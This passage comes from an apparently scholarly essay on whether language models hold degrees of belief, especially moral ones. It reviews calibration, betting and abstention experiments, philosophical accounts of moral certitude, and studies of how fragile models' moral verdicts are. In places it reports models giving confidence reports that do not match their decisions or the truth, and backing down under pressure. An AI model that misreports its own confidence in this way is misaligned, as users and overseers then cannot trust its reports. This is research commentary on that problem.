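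The market's probability is evidence, so a model that estimates 80 per cent before it sees a market at 30 per cent may reasonably lower its estimate. But if it went all the way down to 30 per cent, it would have no reason to bet on either side. This adjustment could therefore explain small bets, but not firm bets against the model's earlier estimate.

In another experiment, Pal and colleagues let models search for a reliably correct answer to a trivia question, but told them to search only if they were unsure. They scored how consistently a model searched less as its confidence rose, from +1 if it always did to −1 if it always searched more. Most scores were positive but moderate. Scores were close to zero for Mistral Small when confidence was measured by what the model stated, and for Llama 3.1 8B when it was measured by token probabilities.

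Pal and colleagues' last experiment is the only one of these that compares repeated sampling with behaviour. They told a model that its answer to a question was wrong and recorded whether it stood by the answer. For three small open models, they measured confidence by repeated sampling as well as by token probabilities. Models generally stood by their more confident answers somewhat more often with either measure. Gemma 2 9B and Llama scored alike with sampling, but Gemma did much better with token probabilities, so the choice of measure can affect which model looks more consistent.

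So there is some evidence that a small model's answer frequencies are related to what it does next. But the score measures only how consistently higher frequencies go with firmer behaviour. If the model behaved like someone 55 per cent confident whenever its answer frequency was 0.7, the score would be the same as long as the order of the answers did not change. A model may also back down because training has made it agreeable, whatever its confidence.

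### Models that ignore the penalty

The same credence should lead to different choices when the stakes change. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that a correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost λ points and abstaining scored zero. Answering with confidence *c* has an expected score of *c* − λ(1 − *c*), which beats abstaining only if *c* is above λ / (1 + λ). That threshold is 0.5 when λ is 1, about 0.91 when λ is 10 and about 0.99 when λ is 100.

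They tested models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and others on questions ranging from grade-school arithmetic to the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam, and measured confidence by asking for a number. The models kept answering almost everything as the penalty rose. With penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5 mini's average stated confidence on the hardest set was 0.67, far below the threshold, and its decisions matched the rule only 26 per cent of the time. Its average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, was −0.54. The average would have been −0.09 if software had applied the rule to the model's stated confidence. Telling the model to use its confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

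The models' stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty, as it should, since a larger penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right. But their stated confidence didn't affect their choices either. Wang and colleagues allow that the models might have another internal probability that fits their decisions better.

GPT-4o's frequent abstentions in the steering study don't necessarily conflict with this, because the prompt there warned it to be careful and never asked it to derive a threshold from a penalty. When the experimenters gave it explicit thresholds, it abstained more as the thresholds rose, but when its confidence was 80 per cent it already abstained half the time at a threshold of only 46 per cent. Under the same instructions, Gemma almost never abstained until the threshold passed 80 per cent, so the experimenters tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced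 the most abstention. When a model doesn't abstain, part of the reason may therefore be that it doesn't follow instructions worded in a particular way.

Wang and colleagues suspect that models have a deep-seated tendency to answer. Smolin and Wilder's screening task avoids this problem because recommending a test and recommending against one are both answers. This may partly explain why GPT-5.6 Terra could turn a ratio of costs into roughly the right threshold.

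### Committed answers and correct answers

In a later paper, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), Dharshan Kumaran, the first author of the steering study, had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. The models did not yet know that they would have a further choice. Kumaran then showed each model its answer and asked whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know".

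The score for predicting this choice is the probability that confidence was higher for an answer the model stood by than for one it withheld, so 0.5 is no better than chance. A similar score for correctness compares right answers with wrong ones. Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, stated confidence scored 0.16 higher on average at predicting whether the model stood by an answer than whether the answer was right. Token probabilities, recalibrated as in the earlier study, predicted both about equally well.

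Such a difference could arise even if stated confidence were just a noisy estimate of correctness, as long as the model withheld every answer below some confidence cut-off. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with token probability. In the four models that answered without reasoning, the remainder still predicted which answers the model would withhold, with a median score of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median score of 0.49.

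Reports fit actions better than they fit the truth, so these results aren't evidence of a gap between report and action. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe of the activations immediately after an answer predicted with a score of 0.94 whether the model would later stand by it, even though the prompt hadn't yet mentioned abstaining. The score for correctness was only about 0.66. A functionalist could take this as evidence that one inner state is behind both the report and the choice. But a credence also has to respond to evidence, and a state that tracks the model's readiness to stand by an answer more closely than the grounds for that answer looks more like resolve than belief. On a moral question, which has no answer key, resolve and belief would be hard to tell apart.

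*Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) found a larger gap between confidence and accuracy in a chess variant. Each player can secretly transfer the king's status to another piece, and capturing the piece that holds it wins the game. On every turn, the model chose a move and stated probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece was. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces that it had rated at least 50 per cent likely to be royal, and was right about one of them. Three other models did better, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was right four times out of eight, but the samples were small.

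Once the rules no longer determined which piece was royal, no predictor that Joshi built, even one with full access to the game's internal state, reliably beat an even spread of probability over the opponent's pieces. The model should therefore have reported low confidence, and its failure was poor calibration. In 91 captures where it had named at least two candidates, it took one of them only 26 per cent of the time, about what chance would produce. This is weak evidence that the model ignored its stated beliefs, because a player may take a piece for ordinary tactical reasons without thinking it royal. A better test would count how often the model could take a piece it thought was probably royal and didn't.

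### Coherence and the martingale property

Credences should also obey the laws of probability. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024), Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths tested whether the probabilities that models stated for related events did so. They often didn't, and the errors resembled people's. The models' repeated judgements of one event also varied most in the middle of the scale, as people's do, and Zhu and Griffiths drew a parallel with the Bayesian Sampler, a model of human probability judgement. Such incoherence doesn't show that models lack beliefs, any more than it shows that people do.

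Credences should also not change in a predictable direction. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a heart tracing will be abnormal. Her credence in heart disease will be 0.6 if it is abnormal and 0.1 if it is normal, so her credence now should be 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.3. If her credence now were 0.2, she would expect the test to raise it on average, so she should already be more confident. A sequence of credences with no predictable drift is called a martingale.

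Yamin and colleagues tested a version of this by asking models for a patient's risk before and after revealing another fact, and for the probability of that fact. The models' answers were typically much less consistent than those of a simple statistical model trained on the real probabilities. No language model was reliably the best, and doing well on the decision tests didn't guarantee coherence.

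In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the martingale property to a model's own answers. The property requires that the model's probabilities stay the same on average over the answers it might give next. The researchers had the model answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with all its earlier answers in view, and recorded its token probabilities before each answer.

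Suppose that in the promise case a model starts with a probability of 0.7 for "wrong". The table shows four ways it might continue after its first answer:

| How the model continues | Probability of "wrong" after "wrong" | Probability of "wrong" after "not wrong" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws afresh every time | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Always repeats its first answer | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
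| Repeats its first answer in four cases out of seven, otherwise draws afresh | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Leans towards "wrong" after either answer | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.79 |

The averages weight the two columns by 0.7 and 0.3. Only the model in the last row violates the property. The others satisfy it for different reasons, one partly because it tends to repeat itself. So although a violation is evidence of incoherence, a model could satisfy the property without having any opinion about promises.

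Falck and colleagues had earlier found violations on artificial tasks such as generating random numbers, and concluded that language models don't in general update as Bayesian reasoners do. Kim and colleagues studied ordinary questions with two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. On a common-sense question, Llama's average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues suggest that the accumulated answers summarize the model's uncertainty for it. Starting the sequence with five answers, each from a fresh run, largely removed the drift. Those five answers are a small sample of the model's answer frequencies, so the frequencies seem to give it something stable to continue from.

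Kim and colleagues describe the settled distribution as the model's true belief, which it can't reach at once. Their accuracy figures make this hard to accept without qualification. Llama got 78 per cent of the common-sense questions right when asked directly. The distribution it settled into got 50 per cent right without the fresh answers and 78 per cent with five of them. If the settled distribution were always a better expression of what the model believes, it would be odd for it to get so many more questions wrong than the direct answers did. They also fine-tuned the models to match their early probabilities to their later ones, which greatly reduced the drift. Calibration improved in some comparisons and worsened in others, and they acknowledge that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian reasoning but not sufficient.

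### Do stronger models agree with themselves more?

The results of these studies differ most on betting. In Pal and colleagues' experiment, capable models bet against their own forecasts, while in Smolin and Wilder's, the strongest models' bets followed from their other responses. The two studies tested different models on different tasks. Smolin and Wilder's models accepted or refused a bet at fixed odds on a case described in the prompt. Pal and colleagues' models had to choose a side and a stake on a future event, betting against a market whose prices might be more accurate than their forecasts. Either the newer models or the easier bets could explain the difference in results.

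There is better evidence that consistency between reports and decisions improves with capability. Consistency rose with general ability across Smolin and Wilder's nine models, and in Yamin and colleagues' tests the stated numbers of GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 left out less than Llama's. Pal and colleagues found a moderate average correlation of 0.51 between a model's consistency and its accuracy on the task, but only 0.17 between consistency and calibration. One exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was no better than the small open models at sticking to answers it was confident in.

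Stronger models aren't clearly better at judging their own answers. In Kumaran's experiments, stated confidence was more closely related to commitment than to correctness, and the difference was about as large in models that reasoned before answering as in those that didn't. According to *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, every model tested was overconfident about which tasks it could complete. Except for Claude models, newer and larger models were generally no better at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through a multi-step task.

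A strong model's stated probability is therefore a fair guide to many of its decisions, though not always to the truth. Its answer frequencies may be a worse guide. Smolin and Wilder took only one answer to each prompt, and Pal and colleagues used repeated sampling only with small models, so neither measured how often a strong model repeats an answer. A strong model that states 70 per cent and acts accordingly might still give the same answer in all 100 runs, as an agent that only wants to be right would.

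## What would it be to have a degree of belief in a moral claim?

The patients in Smolin and Wilder's experiment either had kidney disease or didn't, so there was a fact that could settle a model's bets about them. If a model bets that breaking the promise to the dying friend is wrong, no later event will settle the bet. Ordinary choices don't need settling, but they are hard to interpret because different degrees of belief can lead to the same choice. Someone may keep the promise because she is fairly sure that breaking it would be wrong, or because she thinks there is a small chance that breaking it would be a terrible betrayal.

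### Bets on right and wrong

In *Normative certitude for expressivists*, Ridge (2018) imagines a bookmaker offering odds on act utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is always the one that produces the most welfare. Even someone confident that the theory is false would find the offer puzzling. Ridge thinks moral bets still make sense for an agent who believes that something she cares about depends on the moral truth. For example, a believer in karma expects her lies to hurt her if lying is wrong. Whenever she lies, she is in effect betting that lying isn't wrong, and how much she will risk reflects her degree of belief that it isn't.

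An atheist can make similar bets, but only if she wants to do the right thing, whatever that turns out to be. If she only wanted to keep her promises, her choices would show her confidence that an act kept a promise, not her confidence that keeping promises is right.

Most people don't believe in karma, so Ridge looks at what they would choose if they held a belief of this kind. He accepts that acquiring the belief might change the credence he is trying to measure, just as being offered a bet might.

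A researcher could write a judge into the prompt to settle a bet on a moral claim. If the judge is a panel of philosophers, the bet measures the model's forecast of the panel's verdict. If the judge is infallible, the bet is about the moral claim itself, but the model would have to take seriously a kind of judge that isn't known to exist. One advantage of money bets over ordinary moral choices is that the prize stays the same however serious the wrong would be.

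### Certitude, importance and robustness

Michael Smith's *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation* (2002) distinguishes three ways in which moral judgements vary, which Lenman (2003) summarises in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*. Certitude is how confident someone is in the judgement, importance is how much value or disvalue she thinks is at stake, and robustness is how stable her confidence is when she learns something new.

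How confident someone is in a moral claim, how serious they think the wrong is, and how stable their confidence is vary independently. Someone can be almost certain that not paying taxes is a minor wrong and unsure whether eating factory-farmed chicken is a major one. Equally confident people can also differ in how much a good argument would change their confidence.

A credence is a degree of certainty, but how often a model gives a verdict could instead reflect how serious the act is. People can be equally certain that murder and theft are wrong while thinking murder much worse. A model might call murder wrong more often than theft because murder is more serious, even if the case against each is equally clear.

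Smith used the distinction between certitude, importance and robustness against expressivism, the view that moral judgements express desire-like attitudes such as disapproval rather than beliefs about moral facts. Desires vary in strength and in stability. Stability can stand for robustness, but strength can't stand for both certitude and importance, because someone can have a lot of one and little of the other. An expressivist could say that judging an act right is desiring to desire it, with the strength of the outer desire as certitude and that of the inner one as importance. Smith objects that the opposite assignment would be just as good. He adds that a strong outer desire would always outweigh a weak one, whereas people sometimes let a slight worry about something very important outweigh a firm conviction about something trivial.

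### Replies on behalf of expressivism

Lenman replies by imagining an improved version of the person making the judgement, for example one who is clever and fully informed. Her certitude that she ought to keep the promise is her confidence that her improved self would want her to keep it, and the importance of keeping it is how strongly her improved self would want this. The account is still expressivist because she herself desires to follow her improved self. But MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) object in *Moral Uncertainty* that what a cleverer person would want is an empirical question. Someone could be certain of the answer and still wonder whether that person's approval makes an act right.

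To account for this further doubt, Ridge once proposed that certitude also depends on how strong the desire to follow the adviser is relative to the person's other desires. MacAskill and colleagues reply that falling in love would then make people less certain of morality just by strengthening their other desires. If absolute strength mattered instead, depression could eliminate moral certitude by weakening every desire. Ridge has since given up the proposal because of such problems.

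Andrew Sepielli borrowed an attitude called "being for" from Mark Schroeder's work on moral language. On this account, to think murder wrong is to be for blaming people for murder. Certitude is how strongly someone is for blaming, and importance is how much blame she is for, so she can be strongly for blaming tax evaders only a little. Bykvist and Olson (2012), in *Against the Being For Account of Normative Certitude*, object that depression could weaken this attitude. A threat could also strengthen it for irrelevant reasons. For example, a demon might threaten to torture someone's family unless she is for praising a certain practice. They also doubt that the strength of such an attitude can be compared with a degree of belief, although people can sensibly say that they are surer of 2 + 2 = 4 than of utilitarianism.

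In 2019 Julia Staffel proposed that expressivists first find something in their theory that comes in degrees, then defend rational requirements on those degrees. If they use Schroeder's attitude of "being for", a credence of 0.5 that stealing is wrong becomes being for, to degree 0.5, blaming people for stealing. The second step is needed because the strength of an attitude isn't a credence just because it lies between 0 and 1. Staffel examines whether the standard arguments for coherent credences, which appeal to sure losses and accuracy, also work for such attitudes. Even if they do, expressivists would still have to explain why depression doesn't reduce certitude if it weakens these attitudes.

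The depression objection has a parallel in language models. Raising the sampling temperature moves the shares of two competing one-token verdicts towards one half on every question, much as listlessness weakens all of a person's desires. If listlessness doesn't change how certain a person is of moral claims, raising the temperature might not change how certain a model is of them either.

*Attitudinal Ambivalence* looks for the missing structure in mixed feelings, such as loving and hating the same thing. But people can be torn without being uncertain. Ridge, discussing a different proposal, cites the philosopher Stephen Schiffer's example of Sally, who is ambivalent about whether to call Tom bald but doesn't think she is missing any hidden fact about his hair. By contrast, people who wonder whether to tell a friend about a spouse's infidelity often think that more reflection might help.

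In his 2018 paper, Ridge denies that certitude must be built into the structure of a single attitude. He proposes that expressivists adopt whatever account of credence works for ordinary beliefs, such as one based on how the agent would bet in suitable circumstances. Certitude is then a feature of the agent as a whole, while importance can remain in the content or strength of the judgement. This is the most promising reply, although it has all the problems of betting accounts. If it works, a researcher can ask whether a model has moral credences without first deciding whether its moral verdicts are more like beliefs or desires.

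### Why a choice reveals only a product

When importance is equal, a choice can reveal which of two certitudes is greater. Ridge imagines Jones, who has a credence of 0.9 that pleasure is good and 0.7 that a particular achievement is. Jones thinks they are equally good if both are good at all, so if he can have only one, he should choose the pleasure. When importance also varies, the choice is harder to interpret.

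Suppose that Maya and Tom each consider an act with a benefit of 2. Maya has a credence of 0.3 that the act is wrong, and thinks that its wrongness would have a badness of 10. Tom's credence is 0.6, but he puts the badness at only 5. If both maximise expected moral value, they calculate

Maya: 2 − 0.3 × 10 = −1

Tom: 2 − 0.6 × 5 = −1.

Both refuse, and offering larger benefits wouldn't distinguish them, because each would accept once the benefit exceeded 3. Their choices reveal only the product of credence and badness, and many pairs of numbers have the same product.

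Even this depends on how Maya and Tom decide. Some philosophers think a person should act on the moral theory she finds most credible, whatever is at stake. If Maya and Tom each simply acted on the verdict they found likelier, Maya would perform the act and Tom would refuse.

### Comparing a moral doubt with a known chance

A researcher could separate credence from badness by offering a lottery. It has the same benefit of 2, but with probability *q* it makes the agent do something that she is sure is wrong, and exactly as wrong as the doubtful act would be if it were wrong. Writing *c* for her credence and *B* for the badness, she is indifferent when

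2 − *cB* = 2 − *qB*,

which means that *q* = *c*, whatever the badness. Maya is indifferent when the lottery has a 0.3 chance of the sure wrong, and Tom when it has a 0.6 chance.

The method requires only a judgement that two wrongs are equal, not a numerical scale of wrongness, but mistakes in that judgement bring the original problem back. In the promise case, the researcher might choose a lottery that could make the agent break a similar promise out of laziness. Suppose the agent thinks this would be twice as bad as breaking the promise in order to help the stranger, if that is wrong. She will then be indifferent when *q* is half her credence, so a credence of 0.7 will look like 0.35. To avoid this, the researcher would have to ask her separately how bad breaking the promise to help the stranger would be if it were wrong, and choose an equally bad act for the lottery.

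There may be no single act whose badness matches that of the breach on every moral theory. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.2 in a theory on which the breach has a badness of 5, and 0.1 in another on which it has a badness of 20. Her total credence that the breach is wrong is 0.3, and its expected badness is 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 20 = 3. The lottery gives the right answer, 0.3, only if its sure wrong has a badness of 10, which is the average of 5 and 20 weighted by her credences. To choose that act, the researcher would already need to know how she divides her credence between the theories. The calculation also assumes that badness can be compared across theories, which some philosophers deny.

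The agent must also treat moral doubt like chance. If she feels that knowingly risking a clear wrong is worse than doing something that is only doubtful, *q* will be lower than her credence. A model trained to refuse clearly wrong acts might turn down every lottery, however small the chance of a clear wrong, and its choices would then be evidence of its tendency to refuse rather than of its credence.

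### Advice, argument, hedging and regret

Willingness to seek moral advice can distinguish Maya from Tom without a matching wrong. Suppose an infallible adviser will say whether the act is wrong. Without advice, both refuse to act and get 0. Maya thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the adviser will say the act is permissible, in which case she would do it and gain 2, so the advice is worth 1.4 to her. Tom puts that probability at only 0.4, so the advice is worth 0.8 to him. How bad the act would be if wrong doesn't affect these values, because both would refuse if the adviser said it was wrong. It would matter if the adviser were fallible, since either might do wrong on bad advice.

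For a language model, the adviser could be a person or a stronger model, and the researcher could charge points for the advice. The number of points the model will give up should depend on the benefit of the act and on how likely the model thinks the act is to be permissible. If the model only tells the user to consult someone, that is much weaker evidence, because it may have learned to add such advice to any moral answer.

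New facts and arguments should also affect certitude and importance differently. Suppose we tell the model that the promise was to look after the friend's children, not a houseplant. This should greatly increase how bad it rates a wrongful breach, and may also increase its certitude that the breach is wrong. A good argument that promises lapse when circumstances change unexpectedly should mainly reduce that certitude. If a model's verdicts responded only to how emotional the case was, they would be poor evidence of moral credence. How much a given argument changes the verdicts is a measure of robustness.

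Someone with a middling credence may hedge in words or in action. Beddor's *Fallibility for Expressivists* treats "I believe that lying is wrong, but I might be mistaken" as an expression of moral uncertainty. To hedge in action, someone might help the stranger but ask a neighbour to keep part of the promise. How much benefit they would give up for such a precaution again depends on the product of credence and badness. If Maya and Tom had to perform their act, each would give up as much as 3 units of benefit to remove the risk of wrongdoing.

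Afterwards, she may worry that she did wrong, and so may reconsider her decision, apologise in case she was wrong, or act differently next time. This worry is different from regret over a loss. If she were certain that she was right to help the stranger, she might still be sorry that her friend died disappointed, but she would have no reason to reconsider. A model could also reconsider, apologise or act differently later in a conversation, whether or not it has feelings.

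### Confidence in verdicts and confidence in theories

A moral theory gives verdicts on many acts and usually explains them. Someone's credence that the breach is wrong can come from several theories, if she adds up her credences in all those that condemn it. The same total can therefore come from quite different views about morality:

| Theory | Verdict on the breach | Nadia's credence | Omar's credence |
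|---|---|---|---|
| Promises bind without exception | Wrong | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Loyalty to friends usually comes first | Wrong | 0 | 0.6 |
| Maximise everyone's welfare | Not wrong | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Nadia and Omar both have a credence of 0.7 that breaking the promise is wrong, but they may act differently because they divide that credence differently between the two theories. Nadia's is all in the strict theory, while Omar has 0.1 in the strict theory and 0.6 in the loyalty theory. Suppose helping the stranger has a benefit of 3, and breaking the promise has a badness of 10 on the strict theory and 2 on the loyalty theory. For Nadia, the expected value of breaking the promise is 3 − 0.7 × 10, or −4, so she keeps it. For Omar, it is 3 − (0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 2), or 0.8, so he breaks it.

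Even if answer frequencies exactly matched credences in verdicts, a 70/30 split over the promise wouldn't determine the model's credences in these theories. More questions would help. If breaking a promise to a stranger to help a friend is wrong only under the strict theory, Nadia's credence that it is wrong is 0.7 and Omar's is 0.1. To determine credences in ten theories this way, a researcher would need at least nine suitably different questions. No number of questions about verdicts could determine how credence is divided between two theories that always give the same verdicts for different reasons.

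Frequencies from separate questions may also fit no mixture of these theories. In the example, every theory on which breaking the promise to the stranger is wrong also implies that breaking the promise to the dying friend is wrong. If a model gave the verdict "wrong" in 80 per cent of runs for the stranger but only 70 per cent for the friend, no division of credence among the three theories could produce both figures. The verdicts might reflect a fourth theory, or the model might form them case by case.

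People often hold moral beliefs without having much confidence in any theory that explains them. Someone can be nearly certain, for example, that it is wrong to torture a child for fun. A model could therefore have a credence in the verdict about the promise even if it had no settled credences in moral theories.

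## What do experiments on models' moral verdicts show?

Researchers who put moral questions to models have mostly studied which values the models express. Few experiments were designed to test whether a split verdict is a degree of belief, but many measure how verdicts change with wording, argument and social pressure, or whether verdicts on related questions are consistent.

### MoralChoice and "encoded" beliefs

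In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) gave 28 models a survey called MoralChoice. It has 687 clear scenarios, such as whether a driver should stop for a pedestrian, and 680 ambiguous ones, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother die. Each scenario offers two actions. They presented each scenario in six forms, combining three question templates with both orders of the actions. For each form, they sampled five answers for clear scenarios and ten for ambiguous ones, at a temperature of 1.

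They called the share of answers that favour an action its "action likelihood", and averaged it over the six forms. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 bits if a model always picks the same action and 1 bit if it picks each half the time. They also measured how far the answers agreed across the six forms. If an action has an average likelihood of 2/3, the model may pick it in two thirds of the runs of every form, or always under four forms and never under the other two. The entropy of the average is 0.92 bits either way. But in the second case the entropy within each form is zero, so the model gives firm answers that depend on the wording.

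Most models picked the commonsense action in clear scenarios, and most were uncertain in ambiguous ones. Three small OpenAI models seemed uncertain even in clear scenarios, mainly because their answers depended on the question template and the order of the options. But seven models, including GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, had clear preferences in most of the ambiguous scenarios, with an average split of about 80/20. Scherrer and colleagues suspected that training on human preferences had produced these leanings.

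"Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs" calls beliefs "encoded" because it defines a model's choice by the probabilities the model gives to texts that express that choice. It avoids questionnaires about abstract principles because they assume a respondent with agency, which researchers dispute that models have. But it uses "belief", "preference" and "choice" for much the same quantity. Its questions ask which action to take, not whether an action is wrong, so a model's answers could be split between two actions because both are acceptable, without any doubt. The paper also enters a likelihood of 0.5 whenever a model gives no valid answer to a form of a question, which makes a refusal look like maximum uncertainty.

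If answer frequencies reflected credences, we would expect answers to split more evenly in ambiguous scenarios. We would expect the same if they reflected disagreement in the training text, since writers disagree more about assisted suicide than about running over pedestrians. We therefore can't use MoralChoice to distinguish these explanations.

### Do the choices fit a ranking of wrongs?

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, examined instead whether a model's choices are consistent with one another. If it judges A worse than B and B worse than C, it should judge A worse than C. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick on one-sentence descriptions of seven kinds of wrong: physical harm, emotional harm, unfairness, disloyalty, disrespect for authority, restriction of liberty and violation of something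 sacred.

Seven descriptions make 21 pairs, and for each pair the model had to answer "1" or "2" to say which was morally worse. The researchers presented six groups of descriptions, ranging from the gravest to the mildest, in two orders each, which gave 12 vignette sets for each model and 60 in all. They read the probabilities of "1" and "2" directly from the first token of the answer instead of estimating them by random sampling.

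They compared each set with three mathematical models of choice:

| Choice model | What it requires | Sets that fit, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak utility | A single ranking that the choices follow with probability at least 0.5 in every pair | 36 |
| High certainty | A single ranking that they follow with probability at least 0.9 in every pair | 8 |
| General random utility | Probabilities that a mixture of rankings could produce, with one ranking drawn for each choice | 13 |

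GPT-5.2 did best. Ten of its 12 sets fitted a single ranking, and six fitted it at the 0.9 level. Nine of DeepSeek's sets fitted a single ranking, but none did at the 0.9 level, so its preferences were orderly but weak. No set from Gemini or Llama fitted a mixture of rankings.

The mixture model, which treats each verdict as coming from a randomly drawn ranking, matters most for answer frequencies. Suppose a language model judges an injury worse than a lie 90 per cent of the time, and a lie worse than an act of disloyalty 90 per cent of the time. In any mixture that produces these figures, at least 80 per cent of the rankings must put the injury above the lie and the lie above the disloyalty, so the model should judge the injury worse than the disloyalty at least 80 per cent of the time. If it does so only 60 per cent of the time, its majority verdicts still fit a single ranking, but no mixture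 of rankings can produce all three frequencies.

A population of writers, each with a consistent ranking, would have to pass this test, so the 47 failures are evidence against the idea that each run gives the verdict of one such writer. They are also evidence against treating the frequencies as coherent credences, because someone with a credence of 0.9 in each of the first two comparisons should have a credence of at least 0.8 in the third. A model that fails the test might still have credences, but they would either be incoherent or differ from its answer frequencies.

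But the result depends on the temperature. At a temperature of 2, probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 become 0.75, 0.75 and 0.55, which a mixture of rankings can produce. So post-training that sharpened a model's probabilities could make it fail even if its earlier probabilities fit a mixture. Temperature doesn't affect the weak utility test, because changing it never moves the probability of one of two tokens across 0.5.

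Reversing the order of the two descriptions changed the results far more than it should have. Five models were each tested on six groups, and in 26 of the 30 comparisons the ranking changed or, where no ranking fitted, the pattern of violations did. In one group, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs before the reversal and the second least bad after it. These shifts support the view that some splits are by-products of the test, as Gemma 4's even split in matching pennies was.

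When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, most of the disorder disappeared. Four of the five models now fitted both a single ranking and a mixture of rankings. All four put physical harm first and disloyalty last, but the averaged rankings matched none of the individual sets. Wasson and colleagues call this an artefact of aggregation. Averaging pulls probabilities towards one half, which makes the mixture test easier to pass. It would be fairer to average only the two orders of the same descriptions, which could cancel a bias towards one position and reveal an underlying ranking. The researchers also averaged over groups with different descriptions, and human raters had judged the physical harms more severe than the disloyal acts in every group.

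All five models ran with reasoning switched off, because the method needs a verdict in the first token. Reasoning might make a model's choices more orderly, and Wasson and colleagues leave that question open.

### Changes of wording, narrator and mood

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tests how much a verdict depends on the way someone tells the story. It uses 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information. The researchers then edited the stories without changing the underlying conflict, or changed the instructions.

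| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Small edits, such as a different trivial detail | 7.5% |
| A sentence of self-criticism, self-defence or other people's opinion | 10.8% |
| A different narrative viewpoint, without the forum's own phrases | 24.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict instead of after it | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system message | 22.5% |
| No instructions or fixed verdicts, only the story | 55.0% |

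Small edits probably had some effect of their own, although Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute that effect to noise because three unedited runs failed to agree on 8.3 per cent of dilemmas. Three runs are more likely to include a disagreement than a single new run is to differ from the usual verdict. If a model gives only two different verdicts on a dilemma, sampling alone would change the verdict on at most two thirds as many dilemmas, or about 5.5 per cent.

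The models also changed their verdicts more often on dilemmas where their unedited runs were already split, with correlations ranging from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. This resembles the behaviour of an agent in doubt, who is easier to sway. But some correlation would appear even if the edits had no effect, because two runs of a 70/30 verdict disagree 42 per cent of the time on the same unedited question.

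The sampling temperature was 0.4, which would turn a one-token 70/30 split into about 89/11. The models' apparent steadiness was therefore partly due to this low temperature.

The effect of viewpoint is harder to explain as noise. If a model had a stable credence about who was at fault, retelling the same events in the third person shouldn't change it much, although a narrator's tone can be evidence of what happened. If the model is predicting text, its answer could also change because a story without the forum's phrases no longer looks like a post to that forum. The result therefore somewhat supports the view that the frequencies reflect patterns in the training text.

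The unstructured test also shows how much the instructions affect the verdicts. With the usual instructions, models blamed the narrator in 38.2 per cent of cases. When they saw only the story, they did so in 9.2 per cent, and 21 per cent of responses gave no verdict. A forced choice like the one in the promise case may therefore produce verdicts that a model would rarely give without being asked for one.

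Irrelevant text can also change models' moral judgements. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models and GPT-4.1 moral questions preceded by short pleasant, neutral or unpleasant passages, about a picnic or a foul smell, for example. In MoralChoice's ambiguous scenarios, the passages changed the probability of an action by an average of 10 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model. In the clear scenarios, unpleasant passages lowered Llama 3.2 3B's probability of the moral action by about 30 points. Most of this effect came from adding any passage at all, since results with unpleasant and neutral passages differed by at most nine points for any model.

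The mood of the passage mattered more when models judged other people's conduct. Gemma 3 4B's average probability of answering "It's wrong" was 53 points higher with unpleasant passages than with neutral ones. On longer stories from the Reddit forum, the direction of the effect varied between models. GPT-4.1 was consistently less sensitive than the small models, so the largest figures may not apply to stronger systems.

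The researchers calculated these shifts from the models' probabilities, so random draws can't explain them. A foul smell isn't evidence about whether an act is wrong, so a credence shouldn't respond to it, although some experiments suggest that people's moral judgements do. Shaw and colleagues suggest that stories in the training text often use bad experiences to excuse bad behaviour. When Qwen3 4B reasoned before answering, it wrote that an untidy roommate might have put the user in a bad mood, so it seems to have been predicting what someone would do rather than judging what they should do.

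Larger models are also sensitive to context, and relevant details can affect verdicts as well as irrelevant ones. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) added context of kinds known to affect human moral judgement to MoralChoice scenarios, and nearly all of the 22 models tested responded significantly. Models that agreed with people about the original scenarios did not necessarily respond to context as people did.

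### Argument, memory and pressure

A credence should change in response to a good argument but not to mere pressure. Wang and Koch measured both kinds of change in their eight models. Before any pressure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its most common answer with an average probability of 0.98, but that answer could fall anywhere on the seven-point scale. It expressed moderate views by choosing a middling answer nearly every time. A yes-or-no question would hide this moderation, since the model might answer "wrong" in 100 runs out of 100.

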